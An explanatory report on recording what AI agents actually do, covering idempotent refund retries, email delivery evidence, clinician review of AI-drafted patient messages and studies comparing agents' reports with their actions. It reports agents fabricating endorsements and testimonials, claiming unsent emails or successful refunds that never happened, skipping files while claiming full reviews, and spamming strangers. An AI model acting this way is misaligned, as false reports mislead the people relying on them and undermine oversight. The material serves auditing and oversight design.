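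The harness can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. Sending the refund again may pay the customer twice, but if the harness doesn't retry, the customer may receive nothing. A better prompt won't help, because the missing information is in the database.

Suppose too that a payment program pays out every row in the shop's refunds table. The harness tries again, and the combined log, with invented details, looks like this:

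```
14:02:03.100  harness   attempt 1: add refund, order 7743, $40
14:02:03.140  database  committed, transaction 90412, 1 row
14:02:06.100  harness   attempt 1: timeout, no reply
14:02:06.600  harness   attempt 2: add refund, order 7743, $40
14:02:06.640  database  committed, transaction 90417, 1 row
14:02:06.660  harness   attempt 2: success, transaction 90417
Refunds for order 7743: 2 rows, total $80
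```

The harness's entries (an attempt, a timeout and a success) are all accurate, but someone who read only those would conclude that the customer got 40 dollars, while the database's entries show 80. The shop's limit on unapproved refunds does not catch the mistake, because each refund is below the 50-dollar limit.

### Recording the intent and the outcome

The harness can prepare for a lost reply by writing an intent record before it acts and an outcome record afterwards. The intent record holds the exact command, the target database, the authorization for it and the run's identifier. The outcome record holds the receipt, or the word "unknown" (not "failed") if no receipt arrived.

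Vanlightly recommends the same precaution under its older name, journaling, which means logging every operation before applying it. People can then use the journal to repair the damage, even if software cannot undo it. If the harness logs a refund only after issuing it, a crash between the two steps means the money leaves with no log entry. With an intent record, the same crash leaves an intent without an outcome, so an investigator can see which write to look up.

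The harness must save the intent record permanently before it sends the command. If the record and the refund were in the same transaction and it failed, the database would undo both. The record must also be stored where the agent cannot delete it. In the PocketOS case, an intent record on the deleted volume would have been lost with the volume.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran and what changed. The last field records only the observable result, not the agent's interpretation of it. The record also states whether the action took place in development, staging or production. One motivating case is a coding agent that deletes a production database, where investigators need to find out which command ran, which safeguards checked it and whether a person approved it.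 In the Replit case, separate fields showing the command, its time and its effect could have exposed the contradiction in the agent's confession. In the PocketOS case, the production label would have mattered most.

Exact commands can contain secrets. The agent's request to Railway included the token, so a word-for-word log would have exposed it to everyone with access to the log. The harness should replace the token with an identifier, which is enough to show which credential the agent used.

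To resolve an unknown outcome, the harness has to query the database. The PostgreSQL database can report whether a recent transaction committed, as long as the harness recorded the transaction's ID before the connection failed. Without the ID, the harness can search for the refund, but if it searches before the first attempt has finished, it may find nothing, and a retry would then pay the refund twice.

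### Making a retry harmless

An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique label for the intended act, and the harness sends the same label with every attempt. The database refuses to store two refunds with one key. Suppose the mistaken second charge in the refund example has the number 88213, and the harness uses it to make the key:

```
14:02:03.080  harness   intent: refund $40, order 7743, key refund-88213
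14:02:03.100  harness   attempt 1: key refund-88213
14:02:03.140  database  committed, transaction 90412, 1 row
14:02:06.100  harness   attempt 1: outcome unknown, no reply
14:02:06.600  harness   attempt 2: key refund-88213
14:02:06.630  database  key already present, 0 rows added
14:02:06.650  harness   outcome: committed earlier, transaction 90412
Refunds for order 7743: 1 row, total $40
```

The second attempt adds no new refund, and the harness looks up the one that the first attempt made. The agent can then truthfully say in its 14:02:08 chat reply that the shop has issued a 40-dollar refund. The key also prevents a duplicate if the first attempt is delayed and arrives after the second has succeeded, because the key is already in use by then.

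The hardest part is choosing the key. It has to identify the action rather than the attempt, so a new random label for each attempt would not prevent a repeat. A label that the harness takes from the model's tool call has the same problem, because after a timeout the model may issue a new call with a new identifier. The order number would be too broad. If the customer later returned one item from order 7743, the database would treat that legitimate refund as a repeat. The number of the disputed charge works because the shop should refund that charge only once.

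The database must save the key and the refund in the same transaction. If it saved the key and crashed before saving the refund, every later attempt would look like a repeat of a refund that never happened. It should also compare the amounts, because a request for 45 dollars under the key of a 40-dollar refund is an error that someone should see. It must keep the key for as long as a retry could arrive. A service that discards its keys after a day would issue the refund again if the harness retried on the second day.

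The key protects only the write that carries it. The payment program could lose a reply from the card company in the same way and pay one row twice, so its request to the card company needs a separate key.

### Sending the confirmation with the refund

Emailing the customer creates a further problem, because the shop's database and its email service cannot share a transaction. If the harness sends the email first and the database write fails, the customer has been told about a refund that does not exist. If the harness writes the refund first and crashes before sending the email, the customer gets the money without an explanation and may well complain again.

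A transactional outbox avoids both. In one transaction, the harness adds the refund to the refunds table and the confirmation to a second table, the outbox. The database commits both or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox, passes each message to the email service and marks it as sent. The relay can act once the transaction commits, even if the harness hasn't received a reply, so in the example it could send the confirmation before the harness timed out.

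If the relay itself crashes after handing over the email but before marking it as sent, it will send the email again when it restarts. So as long as the relay eventually recovers, the outbox ensures that each message goes out at least once, but it may go out twice. Each message needs its own identifier so that a receiving program can discard repeats. Some email services can do this, but a customer's inbox often will not, so the customer may see two confirmations of a single refund. This is a much smaller problem than a missing or doubled payment.

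An outbox does not replace the idempotency key. If the harness retried the refund without the key, the second transaction would add another 40-dollar refund and another confirmation email, and the shop would pay 80 dollars in total. With the key, the harness has to add the outbox entry only if the database added a new refund, so that a retry changes neither table.

The outbox also preserves the confirmation's wording for an auditor and links it to transaction 90412. A "sent" mark is evidence that the email service accepted the message, but the message may not have been delivered.

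## Emails: the messages sent by agents in the AI Village

When the shop's outbox marks a confirmation as sent, other mail servers may still have to handle the message. Any of them can refuse, delay or drop it, sometimes days after the agent's run has ended. In late 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them to addresses the agents had made up.

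### The experiment

AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage, runs the AI Village to see what agents do with open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and the agents share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave 19 models 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or running a merchandise store, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Anyone can replay the sessions and read the agents' messages and reasoning, so outsiders know far more about these emails than about most agents' correspondence.

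### About 300 attempts and a few dozen recipients

In October the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. In November they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post from that month, reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns, and that a few dozen reached a person. Neither the post nor Tekofsky's review gives an exact figure or explains how the organisers counted.

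The organisers have not published a total for the year, but the agents attempted to send at least several hundred emails. The November post originally said that the agents "sent" about 300, and the organisers later changed this to "attempted to send". Either wording can be right, because a message to an invented address still leaves the sender's account. The agents sent hundreds more emails at Christmas, and nobody has reported how many of those arrived.

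Most of the emails contained false statements. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the agents down twice, in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim in later emails. In one, an agent credited Heifer with a test of the tool's loading speed that another agent had run. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally", although its own notes recorded the rejection. For the puzzle game, the agents invented testimonials from teachers, user numbers, and adoption by "major healthcare organizations nationwide". Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven emails, and AI Village judged them all truthful.

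A log of recipients and subject lines would have made this look like an ordinary publicity campaign. A summary is also a poor substitute for the emails and the charity's replies. For example, the Claude model that wrote AI Digest's timeline reported "zero responses" from the charities, omitting both rejections.

During the AI Village's merchandise goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending outreach emails that it had not sent, and a fan wrote in to point this out. In an earlier goal, o3 convinced the other agents that a contact list of 93 people existed when it did not. Tekofsky also describes a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. A delivery log can show that no email left the account, though not what the agent intended.

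### Rob Pike's complaint

On 22 December the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, mostly to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). A Claude model wrote most of that page too, and the page carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. It reports that by Christmas Day the agents had received one confirmed positive response, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business.

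One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. He posted it online with a furious message to the people responsible, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced how the email was sent. He could not easily find it in the Village's replay, so he downloaded the data behind the page and had a coding agent search it. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 had obtained Pike's email address at 18:37 UTC on 25 December by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email address. Opus 4.5 then needed several sessions to fill in Gmail's form, and reported success at 18:43.

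The agents had a checklist for proving that they had sent an email. In this case, Opus 4.5 recorded that it had clicked Send, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and that the new email was at the top. These checks established only that Gmail had accepted the message. The emails to invented addresses would have passed them too, because Gmail files a message under Sent even if the recipient's address turns out not to exist. The checklist also provided no evidence of appreciation, which the goal required. Pike's angry post, which came from outside the log, proved that he had received and read the email.

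Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. AI Digest gives the time of van Rossum's reply, "Stop", as 18:10 on Christmas Day. But Opus 4.5 recorded emailing him at 10:28 Pacific time, which is 18:28 UTC. If AI Digest's time is also in UTC, either it is wrong or another agent had emailed him earlier. Readers could tell which from the identifier of the email he was answering.

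On 26 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and added the rule to their standing instructions. Later that day he barred them from commenting on or contributing to GitHub projects. Binksmith wrote in a reply, which Willison quotes, that probably little time had been wasted, but that the organisers should probably have made the change during the poverty goal.

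Willison's main objection was that the agents could email strangers without any human review, whether or not the emails were accurate. He at first thought that closing their email accounts would have been a better remedy than an instruction, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. A log of the organisation's own email accounts would miss anything sent from such an account, so the operator also needs to record what the agent does in its browser.

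### What a mail server's reply proves

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Each email should carry a Message-ID, a unique string added by the sender's software or its first mail server. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) specifies that a Message-ID belongs to exactly one version of one message, so a revised email needs a new one. A reply should contain the original email's Message-ID in a line called In-Reply-To. That line in van Rossum's complaint could have identified the email he was answering.

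After one server sends a message, the receiving server returns a three-digit code. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) defines the codes by their first digit.

| Evidence | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reply beginning with 2, usually 250 | The server accepted the message and must deliver it, keep trying or report a failure | Whether the mailbox exists |
| Reply beginning with 4 | The server refused for a temporary reason, and the sender still holds the message | Whether a later attempt will work |
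| Reply beginning with 5 | The server refused permanently | Whether a corrected address would work |
| Bounce notice | Delivery failed after a server had accepted the message | Whether the recipient can be reached another way |
| Answer from the recipient | The message arrived | Whether a person or an automatic reply produced it |

The log must state which server sent the code. An agent's message usually goes first to the operator's own email service, which may accept almost any well-formed address. That service then contacts the recipient's mail server, which returns its own code. "Message sent" in Gmail refers only to the first step. Commercial email services often report a message as "delivered" once the recipient's server accepts it, although that server may still fail to put it in a mailbox.

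Some of these later failures are unavoidable, according to the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a revision of the standard. For example, a company's outer mail server may accept a message for an inner server that it cannot consult at the time. If the inner server rejects the message, the outer one must send a bounce notice. The notice can take days to arrive, because the revision calls for servers to keep retrying temporary failures for at least four or five days before giving up.

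The absence of a bounce doesn't prove delivery either. The 2025 text calls dropping mail without notice "extremely dangerous", but acknowledges that servers are permitted to do it in practice, mainly with mail they are confident is fraudulent or harmful. A server may also accept an email and put it in the spam folder, where the recipient may never see it. Some senders embed a tiny image and count its download as proof that someone opened the message. This is weak evidence because many mail programs download images automatically and others block them.

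### Who sent it

SMTP does not check who wrote a message, so many organisations add a signature called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server hashes the body, including any attachments, and selected header lines, then signs the hashes with a private key. The receiving server looks up the matching public key under the sender's domain name and checks that the signed parts have not changed.

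Under *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), a valid signature means that the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message. The domain name is the only identity that the check must produce. The standard deliberately separates the signer from the author, and neither has to match the address on the From line. A domain can add an identifier for the agent or user it signed for, but the domain's owner decides what that identifier means.

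The email to Pike came from `claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org`, and GPT-5.2 had an address at the same domain. A DKIM signature for `agentvillage.org` would have been equally valid for either agent and would not have identified Binksmith or Sage. The visible name was also misleading, and Willison noticed people blaming Anthropic, which made the model but had no part in running the experiment.

The email to Pike at least included a link to the Village. The researcher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent that introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, and Fast Company reported that the person behind it, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue, took most of a month to come forward. DKIM could have confirmed the email's domain on the first day, but it would not have helped Shevlin find Yue.

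Email has separate lines for a message's author and its sender. In Resnick's example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, so the author's address goes on the From line and the secretary's on the Sender line. An agent that sends an employee's text could follow the same convention. If the agent both writes and sends the email, its address goes on the From line and there is no Sender line. The email might then not identify anyone the agent represents, so the operator's log needs a separate entry for that person.

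The harness should take that name from a verified login, since an agent can be wrong about who it is working for. Bau Lab (2026), a university research group, describes an agent that sent a made-up emergency message to its whole contact list after someone impersonated its owner. A log based on the agent's belief would have wrongly listed the owner as the person behind the message.

DKIM has two further weaknesses as evidence. Domains replace their keys, and once the old public key is gone, nobody can check an old signature unless someone kept a copy. An operator that wants to rely on a signature a year later should store the public key with the email. The signature also doesn't cover the addresses that servers use for delivery, so anyone who has a signed email can send it on to other people without invalidating the signature. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) argues for a successor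 that would sign each email's source and destination, but it is still a draft.

### Ten emails and three bounces

Suppose that the shop learns that a kettle it sells can overheat, and asks its agent to warn the ten customers who bought one. Three of them used addresses at the same company, whose outer mail server accepts everything. They have since left, and the company has closed their mailboxes. The combined log, with invented details, looks like this:

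```
09:00:10  harness   messages 1-10: ten tool calls, all returned "success"
09:00:14  service   messages 1-10: recipients' servers replied 250
09:00:30  agent     summary: "I have contacted all ten customers."
10:04:51  bounce    message 3: no such mailbox
10:04:52  bounce    message 6: no such mailbox
10:04:52  bounce    message 9: no such mailbox
```

The ten success results are accurate, because the email service accepted every message. But the agent claimed more in its summary than the evidence supports. Before the bounces arrived, nobody knew whether any customer had received the warning, and an hour later at least three of the ten had not. A manager who read only the summary would think the job was finished while three customers were still using the kettle.

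The bounces arrived after the agent's run had ended, so it had not ignored any evidence. The harness could reduce the risk of this error by returning "accepted for delivery" instead of "success". The agent could then truthfully write that it had sent ten warnings and that delivery was unconfirmed. After the bounces, the shop's record should show that ten emails were accepted, of which three failed and seven had no reported failure, and that none are known to have been read. Staff could then phone the three customers whose emails had bounced.

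This works only if a program matches each bounce to the original email. When the harness sends a message, it should save the Message-ID, the email service's own identifier and every recipient's address. Both identifiers are needed because the service's later reports usually include its own, while a bounce notice from another server may include only the Message-ID. An SMTP extension published by the Internet Society (2003) also lets the sender attach information that is returned in the notice to identify the failed recipient and the original transmission.

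The log needs a separate status for each recipient. If the shop had sent one email to all ten customers, the server could have accepted it for everyone and then failed to deliver it to three. In that case, Klensin requires the server to reply OK and then send one or more notices listing the failures. If the log had only one status for the whole message, "bounced" would be wrong for seven customers and "accepted" would be misleading for the other three.

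The program should add the bounce as a new entry linked to the original and leave the original unchanged. The original entry is still true, and an investigator may need to know what the shop could have known at 09:30. The program should also link the bounce to the agent's summary, so that anyone who opens the summary sees the correction. If a notice matches no known message, the program should keep it for a person to examine, because it may be forged or may concern an email that the log missed.

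Bounce notices go to the return address that the sending server supplies, which can differ from the address on the From line. Each Village agent used an ordinary Gmail account, so the notices would probably have landed in the agent's own inbox. Leaving them there is risky because the agent might clear them away with its other mail. Tekofsky reports that one Village agent, Gemini 3 Pro, archived every email at once to meet a goal of emptying its inbox. The shop should direct bounces to a program that runs independently of the agent, and keep it running for at least five days after the last email.

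### The record of a sent email

The shop should copy the final text from the message it passed to the email service, not from the agent's draft. It should take the recipients from the delivery instructions, called the envelope, because the headers may omit some of them. Mail software usually removes the blind-copy line before sending, so the customer's copy of an email would not show that the shop had blind-copied someone else.

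Times need an explicit offset from UTC, because without one, a single email can look like several. The email to Pike is timed 18:43 UTC in the Village's data, but the agent's Gmail account showed 10:43 AM, and Pike's screenshot showed 5:43 AM, which fits a time zone eleven hours ahead of UTC.

For the refund example, the email's record could look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | What it can settle | Entry for the refund email |
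|---|---|---|
| Final body | What the shop told the customer | "We have refunded $40 for the duplicate charge on order 7743." |
| Attachments | Which documents went with it | `receipt-7743.pdf`, stored copy and hash |
| Recipients | Who was sent a copy | To: the customer's address; blind copy: the shop's accounts department |
| Sending identity | Which account and agent sent it | `refunds@shop.example`, refund agent, session 5521 |
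| Person or body represented | On whose behalf | The shop, under its rule for refunds up to $50; no individual approver |
| Message-ID | Which version of the email a reply or bounce concerns | `confirm-88213@shop.example` |
| Service's identifier | Where to find it in the email service's log | `em-60417` |
| Linked act | Which refund it confirms | Transaction 90412 |
| Acceptance by the service | Whether it left the shop | 14:02:04 -05:00, both recipients |
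| Later events | What happened afterwards | Customer's server replied 250 at 14:02:09 -05:00; no bounce after five days; no reply |

If the customer denies getting the email, the shop can ask the operator of the customer's mail server to look up the Message-ID. The operator may no longer have the logs, since the shop doesn't control how long they are kept.

The shop controls how long it keeps its own copy. An anonymous industry guide, transactional-email-api's *Audit Logs for Agent Email* (2026), recommends keeping identifiers and other details for longer than the email's text where possible. That works for a routine refund, but it would have suited the Village's emails to charities poorly, because nobody could have learned about the false endorsements from the identifiers.

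## Messages to patients: what the AI drafted and what the clinician sent

The AI Village's agents emailed strangers without anyone checking the text first, but hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages often have a doctor, nurse or pharmacist edit, discard or send each draft. The patient may receive something very different from what the AI wrote. A hospital that keeps only the sent message can't tell how much of it the clinician wrote, or whether the clinician checked the rest.

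### From draft to reply

Patients write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their health record. Those whose records are with Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, sent 1.34 billion such messages between 2020 and 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. Epic has added AI drafts to the inbox where clinicians answer them. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how this worked in an early trial at Stanford:

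1. A small language model sorts the patient's message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
2. The category determines the instructions for a larger model, GPT-4. The software adds the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit.
3. GPT-4 writes a draft, which the clinician sees along with the patient's message.
4. The clinician clicks "start with draft" or "start blank reply", or ignores both and uses the ordinary reply button.
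5. The clinician finishes the text and sends it.

A hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, used the same system and prevented clinicians from sending a draft directly from the screen that displayed it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinician's review as mandatory. The software required clinicians to open the draft as a reply but could not ensure that they read it.

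### How much of the draft reached the patient

The Stanford trial lasted five weeks in the summer of 2023 and covered 162 clinicians. Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", even if the clinician then deleted every word. On average, a clinician used the draft in 20% of the replies for which one was available. Clinicians who answered the most messages used drafts less, so across all clinicians, drafts were used in about 14% of such replies. The drafts saved no measurable time, although the clinicians who answered surveys reported less strain.

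The 2024 Groningen study shows that this click can be a misleading measure of how much AI text is sent. It compared drafts with sent messages for 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started with the draft in 529 cases (58%). By one standard measure of shared words, 302 of those 529 replies matched the draft by less than 10%. That would leave 227, about a quarter of all replies, with a substantial amount of AI text. A second measure gave the same 302 replies a median overlap of 58%, so the true share could be well above a quarter. The paper also reports a percentage of "words adjusted", but this compares only the lengths of the two texts, so a complete rewrite of the same length would score zero.

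None of these measures accounts for meaning. In the paper's sample exchange, the draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample, while the clinician's reply said four. In a score based on shared words, that correction would count the same as a change from "hello" to "hi", so the log should keep both texts in full, not just a score.

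A larger study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), used audit logs, in which the record software lists who opened or changed what and when. The study followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff chose the draft in 19.4% of cases. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. Nobody sent those drafts, and a log that failed to mark them as unsent could make it look as if the patients had received advice.

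Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for those written from scratch. This doesn't prove that drafts save time, because clinicians probably choose them for easier messages. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a newer study in which turnaround became slower where clinicians had the tool, but using it was associated with faster replies. In the Groningen logs, clinicians who kept much of the draft wrote for a median of 74 seconds instead of 88, but took 53 seconds instead of 34 before starting, so the total was nearly the same.

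More recent pilots have found somewhat higher use. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026) cites one in which staff used 38% of drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3.

### Errors that physicians missed

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice when a draft is wrong. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to invented patients, and that four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if it were stomach flu.

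At least 65% of the physicians missed any given error, and between 35% and 45% sent any given faulty draft unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

If at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least 20% edited the draft and still left the error in. A logged edit is therefore poor evidence that the clinician checked the medical content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them, but many of those edits may have concerned tone or length.

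The simulation was small, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. But they knew they were there to review drafts, and 4 faulty drafts in 18 is a lot. The researchers suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, a more accurate AI could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Human checking does work in some settings. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare a note with what was said. Omissions are harder to find, according to the same paper, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. The draft about the child was dangerous because of what it left out, and only five of the 20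 physicians flagged it.

Newer models still write differently from clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and tested models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The models' replies were often too long, lacked follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

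### A record of the review

A log entry marked "approved by clinician" shows only that someone pressed a button. The table lists what else to record, using the example of an invented patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee.

| Field | Entry | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | "You can take ibuprofen with food for up to three days." | What the AI proposed |
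| Sent text | "Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin. It can cause serious bleeding. I'll call you today about other options." | What the clinician told the patient |
| Difference | Advice reversed; no sentence kept | What the clinician changed |
| Time open | Draft on screen for 48 seconds; medication list opened for 12 | Whether there was time to read and check |
| Sender | Dr Reyes, physician, own login, 10:19:40 | Who approved the message, and with what licence |
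| Notice about AI | None; the clinic treated the message as reviewed | What the patient knew |

Hospitals already collect some of this. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all health record systems log who viewed or changed which part of a chart, and lawyers use those logs in malpractice cases. The AI's draft is the record most likely to be lost, because a hospital may see no reason to keep text that a clinician has replaced. Without the draft, an investigator can't tell whether Dr Reyes corrected a dangerous message or sent a good one unchanged.

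Time on screen is better evidence that a clinician skipped a review than that they did one. Nobody can read a 100-word draft in two seconds, but a draft that stays open for ten minutes may mean only that the clinician was interrupted. For this reason, the Groningen researchers excluded messages with more than ten minutes between the last viewing and the start of a reply. Recording what else the clinician opened also helps. A physician who looked at the medication list before answering a question about ibuprofen probably considered whether it would interact with the patient's other drugs.

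Differences between the draft and the sent message also need interpretation. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which changes to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, while scheduling changes took the most time in total because they were so common. A hospital that counted edits without sorting them by type would mostly count scheduling changes. Identical texts are ambiguous too, because the draft may have been right.

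Keeping all this creates a detailed record of how each clinician works, which a manager could use to push people to answer faster. The log can also count against a careful clinician who had a sound reason to delete a draft's recommendation of urgent care but never wrote the reason down. The hospital should therefore restrict access to the timing data and use it mainly to investigate complaints and check whether review is working.

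### California's disclosure rule

In California, evidence of review also affects what a clinic must tell the patient. *California AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (BCLP, *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*). The disclaimer goes at the beginning of an email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at both the start and the end of an audio message (Fox Rothschild, *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities*, 2024).

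None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The sender's role therefore matters, because a receptionist's approval would not count. The exemption can't cover an AI that answers patients without a clinician reading the reply first. For drafts in the clinician's inbox, a clinic can normally omit the disclaimer.

The law does not define a review or require the clinic to keep evidence of one. A physician who sends a draft two seconds after opening it has not read it, so the exemption does not apply and the message needed a disclaimer. The patient cannot know this, and neither can a regulator unless the clinic logged when the draft was opened and sent. The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that it or the state's osteopathic board would have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, but either board would have trouble proving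 a violation from the sent message alone. The lawyer Carolyn Metnick advises clinics not to let review become "a rubber stamp of approval", and mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

The exemption is reasonable in that a warning about AI may needlessly worry a patient when a physician has checked the reply and takes responsibility for it. UC San Diego Health considered that objection and decided to tell patients anyway, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Its notice reads, "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. This tells patients more than silence would, but a fixed notice would be false whenever a physician sent a draft unedited. A program could choose the wording by comparing the draft with the sent text,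 and the log should record the notice the patient received.

### Whether approval makes the clinician responsible

Hospitals have good reasons to hold the clinician who sends an AI-drafted message responsible for it. The clinician can open the chart, may know the patient, and can stop the message. Being named as the approver also gives the clinician a reason to read the draft carefully. If nobody were responsible for the reply, the hospital and the software company could each blame the other when it harmed a patient.

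But this argument holds only if the approver had a realistic chance of catching the error. In the simulation, the log would have recorded a licensed physician's approval for every faulty message sent. Since most physicians missed each error, replacing one approver with another would probably not have helped. The hospital chooses the tool, decides how it displays drafts and sets the workload. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes in the inbox per day, with 37% of the work outside normal hours. If a hospital expects faster replies because it has bought an AI tool, and then blames the physician for sending an unchecked reply, the recorded approval shifts the blame without making patients any safer.

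A fair judgement of a quick approval depends on the other fields in the log. If one physician sends unedited drafts after two seconds while colleagues with similar workloads take a minute, that physician should explain why. If the whole clinic takes two seconds, the people who run it are mostly at fault. A hospital can also test how reliable its reviewers' approvals are before depending on them, by planting errors in drafts for invented patients, as Biro and colleagues did. A tamper-evident log can show whether a record was altered, but not whether the reviewer read the draft carefully.

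The refund example avoids this problem only because 40 dollars is below the shop's limit. For a 60-dollar refund, the agent would have to ask an employee. If the employee's screen showed only the amount and an "approve" button, the employee could not tell whether the charge was really a duplicate, and it would be unfair to blame them for a mistaken refund. The shop should display both charges next to the proposed refund and email, and log exactly what was on the screen. The approval should cover only that amount, account and wording, so the agent must ask again if it changes any of them.

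## Experiments that compare agents' reports with their actions

An agent usually ends a task by sending the user a message about what it did, which is often the only output the user reads. Replit's agent wrongly told its customer that the deleted data couldn't be recovered, and an agent in the AI Village said it had sent emails that it hadn't, but single cases don't show how common false reports are. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured this by comparing agents' messages with databases, files and records of tool calls. In the study closest to everyday use, 37% of coding agents' reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

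### Refunds missing from the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a program plays the customer and the agent can look up and change records. The benchmark compares the final state of those records with the correct one, regardless of what the agent wrote. The eight models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. One case closely resembles the refund example. An agent told an airline customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of one.

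These false successes made up about 6% of all runs. Advani found them with a program that searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully". The program did not check each claim separately, so it may also have counted runs in which an agent issued a refund the rules forbade and truthfully reported it. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the program's labels in a sample of 200.

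The agents presented between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking. The share was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the facts, but there were only 15 telecom cases and the tasks differed in other ways.

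Advani also analysed 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field. The agent recorded success in 75.8% of these runs. This figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. It also excludes runs that recorded nothing and agent designs that always recorded success.

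A company might use a second language model to catch such errors. Advani had five models read transcripts of tau2-bench runs and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The best result was 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the judges, which could not query the database.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simpler claim, that the agent had read the files it was supposed to review. They wrote five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within what each model can take in at once, so every task was feasible. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to lie.

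The researchers ran eight commercial models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code, for 1,140 runs in total. They recorded every tool call and its result. They counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unread in 68% of runs.

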